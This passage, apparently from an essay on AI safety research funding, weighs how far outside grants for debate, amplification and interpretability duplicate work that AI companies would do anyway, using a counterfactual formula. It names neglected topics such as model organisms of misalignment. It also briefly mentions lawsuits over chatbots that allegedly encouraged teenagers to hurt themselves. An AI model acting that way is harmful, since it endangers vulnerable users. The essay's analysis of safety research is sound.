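By contrast, their analysis implies that outside funding for debate and amplification was more likely to add something. Neither was ready to help deployed systems, so companies had little commercial reason to pay for them. The lack of adoption that raises u in the formula also raises r for outside grants, because it suggests that companies might not have paid for the work themselves.

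But commercial incentives don't explain everything. Delaney and colleagues deliberately left out the values of founders and employees, although all three companies cited safety as a reason for their founding. OpenAI set up its Superalignment team, and Google DeepMind had an oversight team, long before either method could improve a product. Some outside grants for debate may have duplicated these teams' research.

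The formula can allow for this. If companies would have done a share a of the work anyway, the outside work is worth only r × (1 − a). With an r of 0.9 and half the work duplicated, the effective r is 0.45, and the loss in the worked example rises from 1.6 to 8.8 FTE-years. The alternative needs the same discount, because companies also have reasons to study interpretability. It can attract technical staff, help them meet rules on explaining automated decisions, and lead to better models. If they would have done half of that work anyway too, the two discounts cancel.

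Duplication is therefore a stronger argument for moving people into topics that companies neglect. Delaney and colleagues identified three topics that had few or no papers and that companies were unlikely to gain stronger incentives to study: multi-agent safety, building AI systems that are safe by design, and model organisms of misalignment, which are models deliberately given a fault so that researchers can study it. Strauss and colleagues argue that profit motives also discourage rigorous research into harm from deployed products, and point to lawsuits over chatbots that allegedly encouraged teenagers to hurt themselves.

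Some oversight research is neglected in the same way. Irving told 80,000 Hours that the leading companies do hardly any theory, because experiments have worked so well for them. If he is right, an outside grant to prove when debate rewards honesty would have duplicated very little, whereas a grant for a better reward model might have paid for work a company was already doing.
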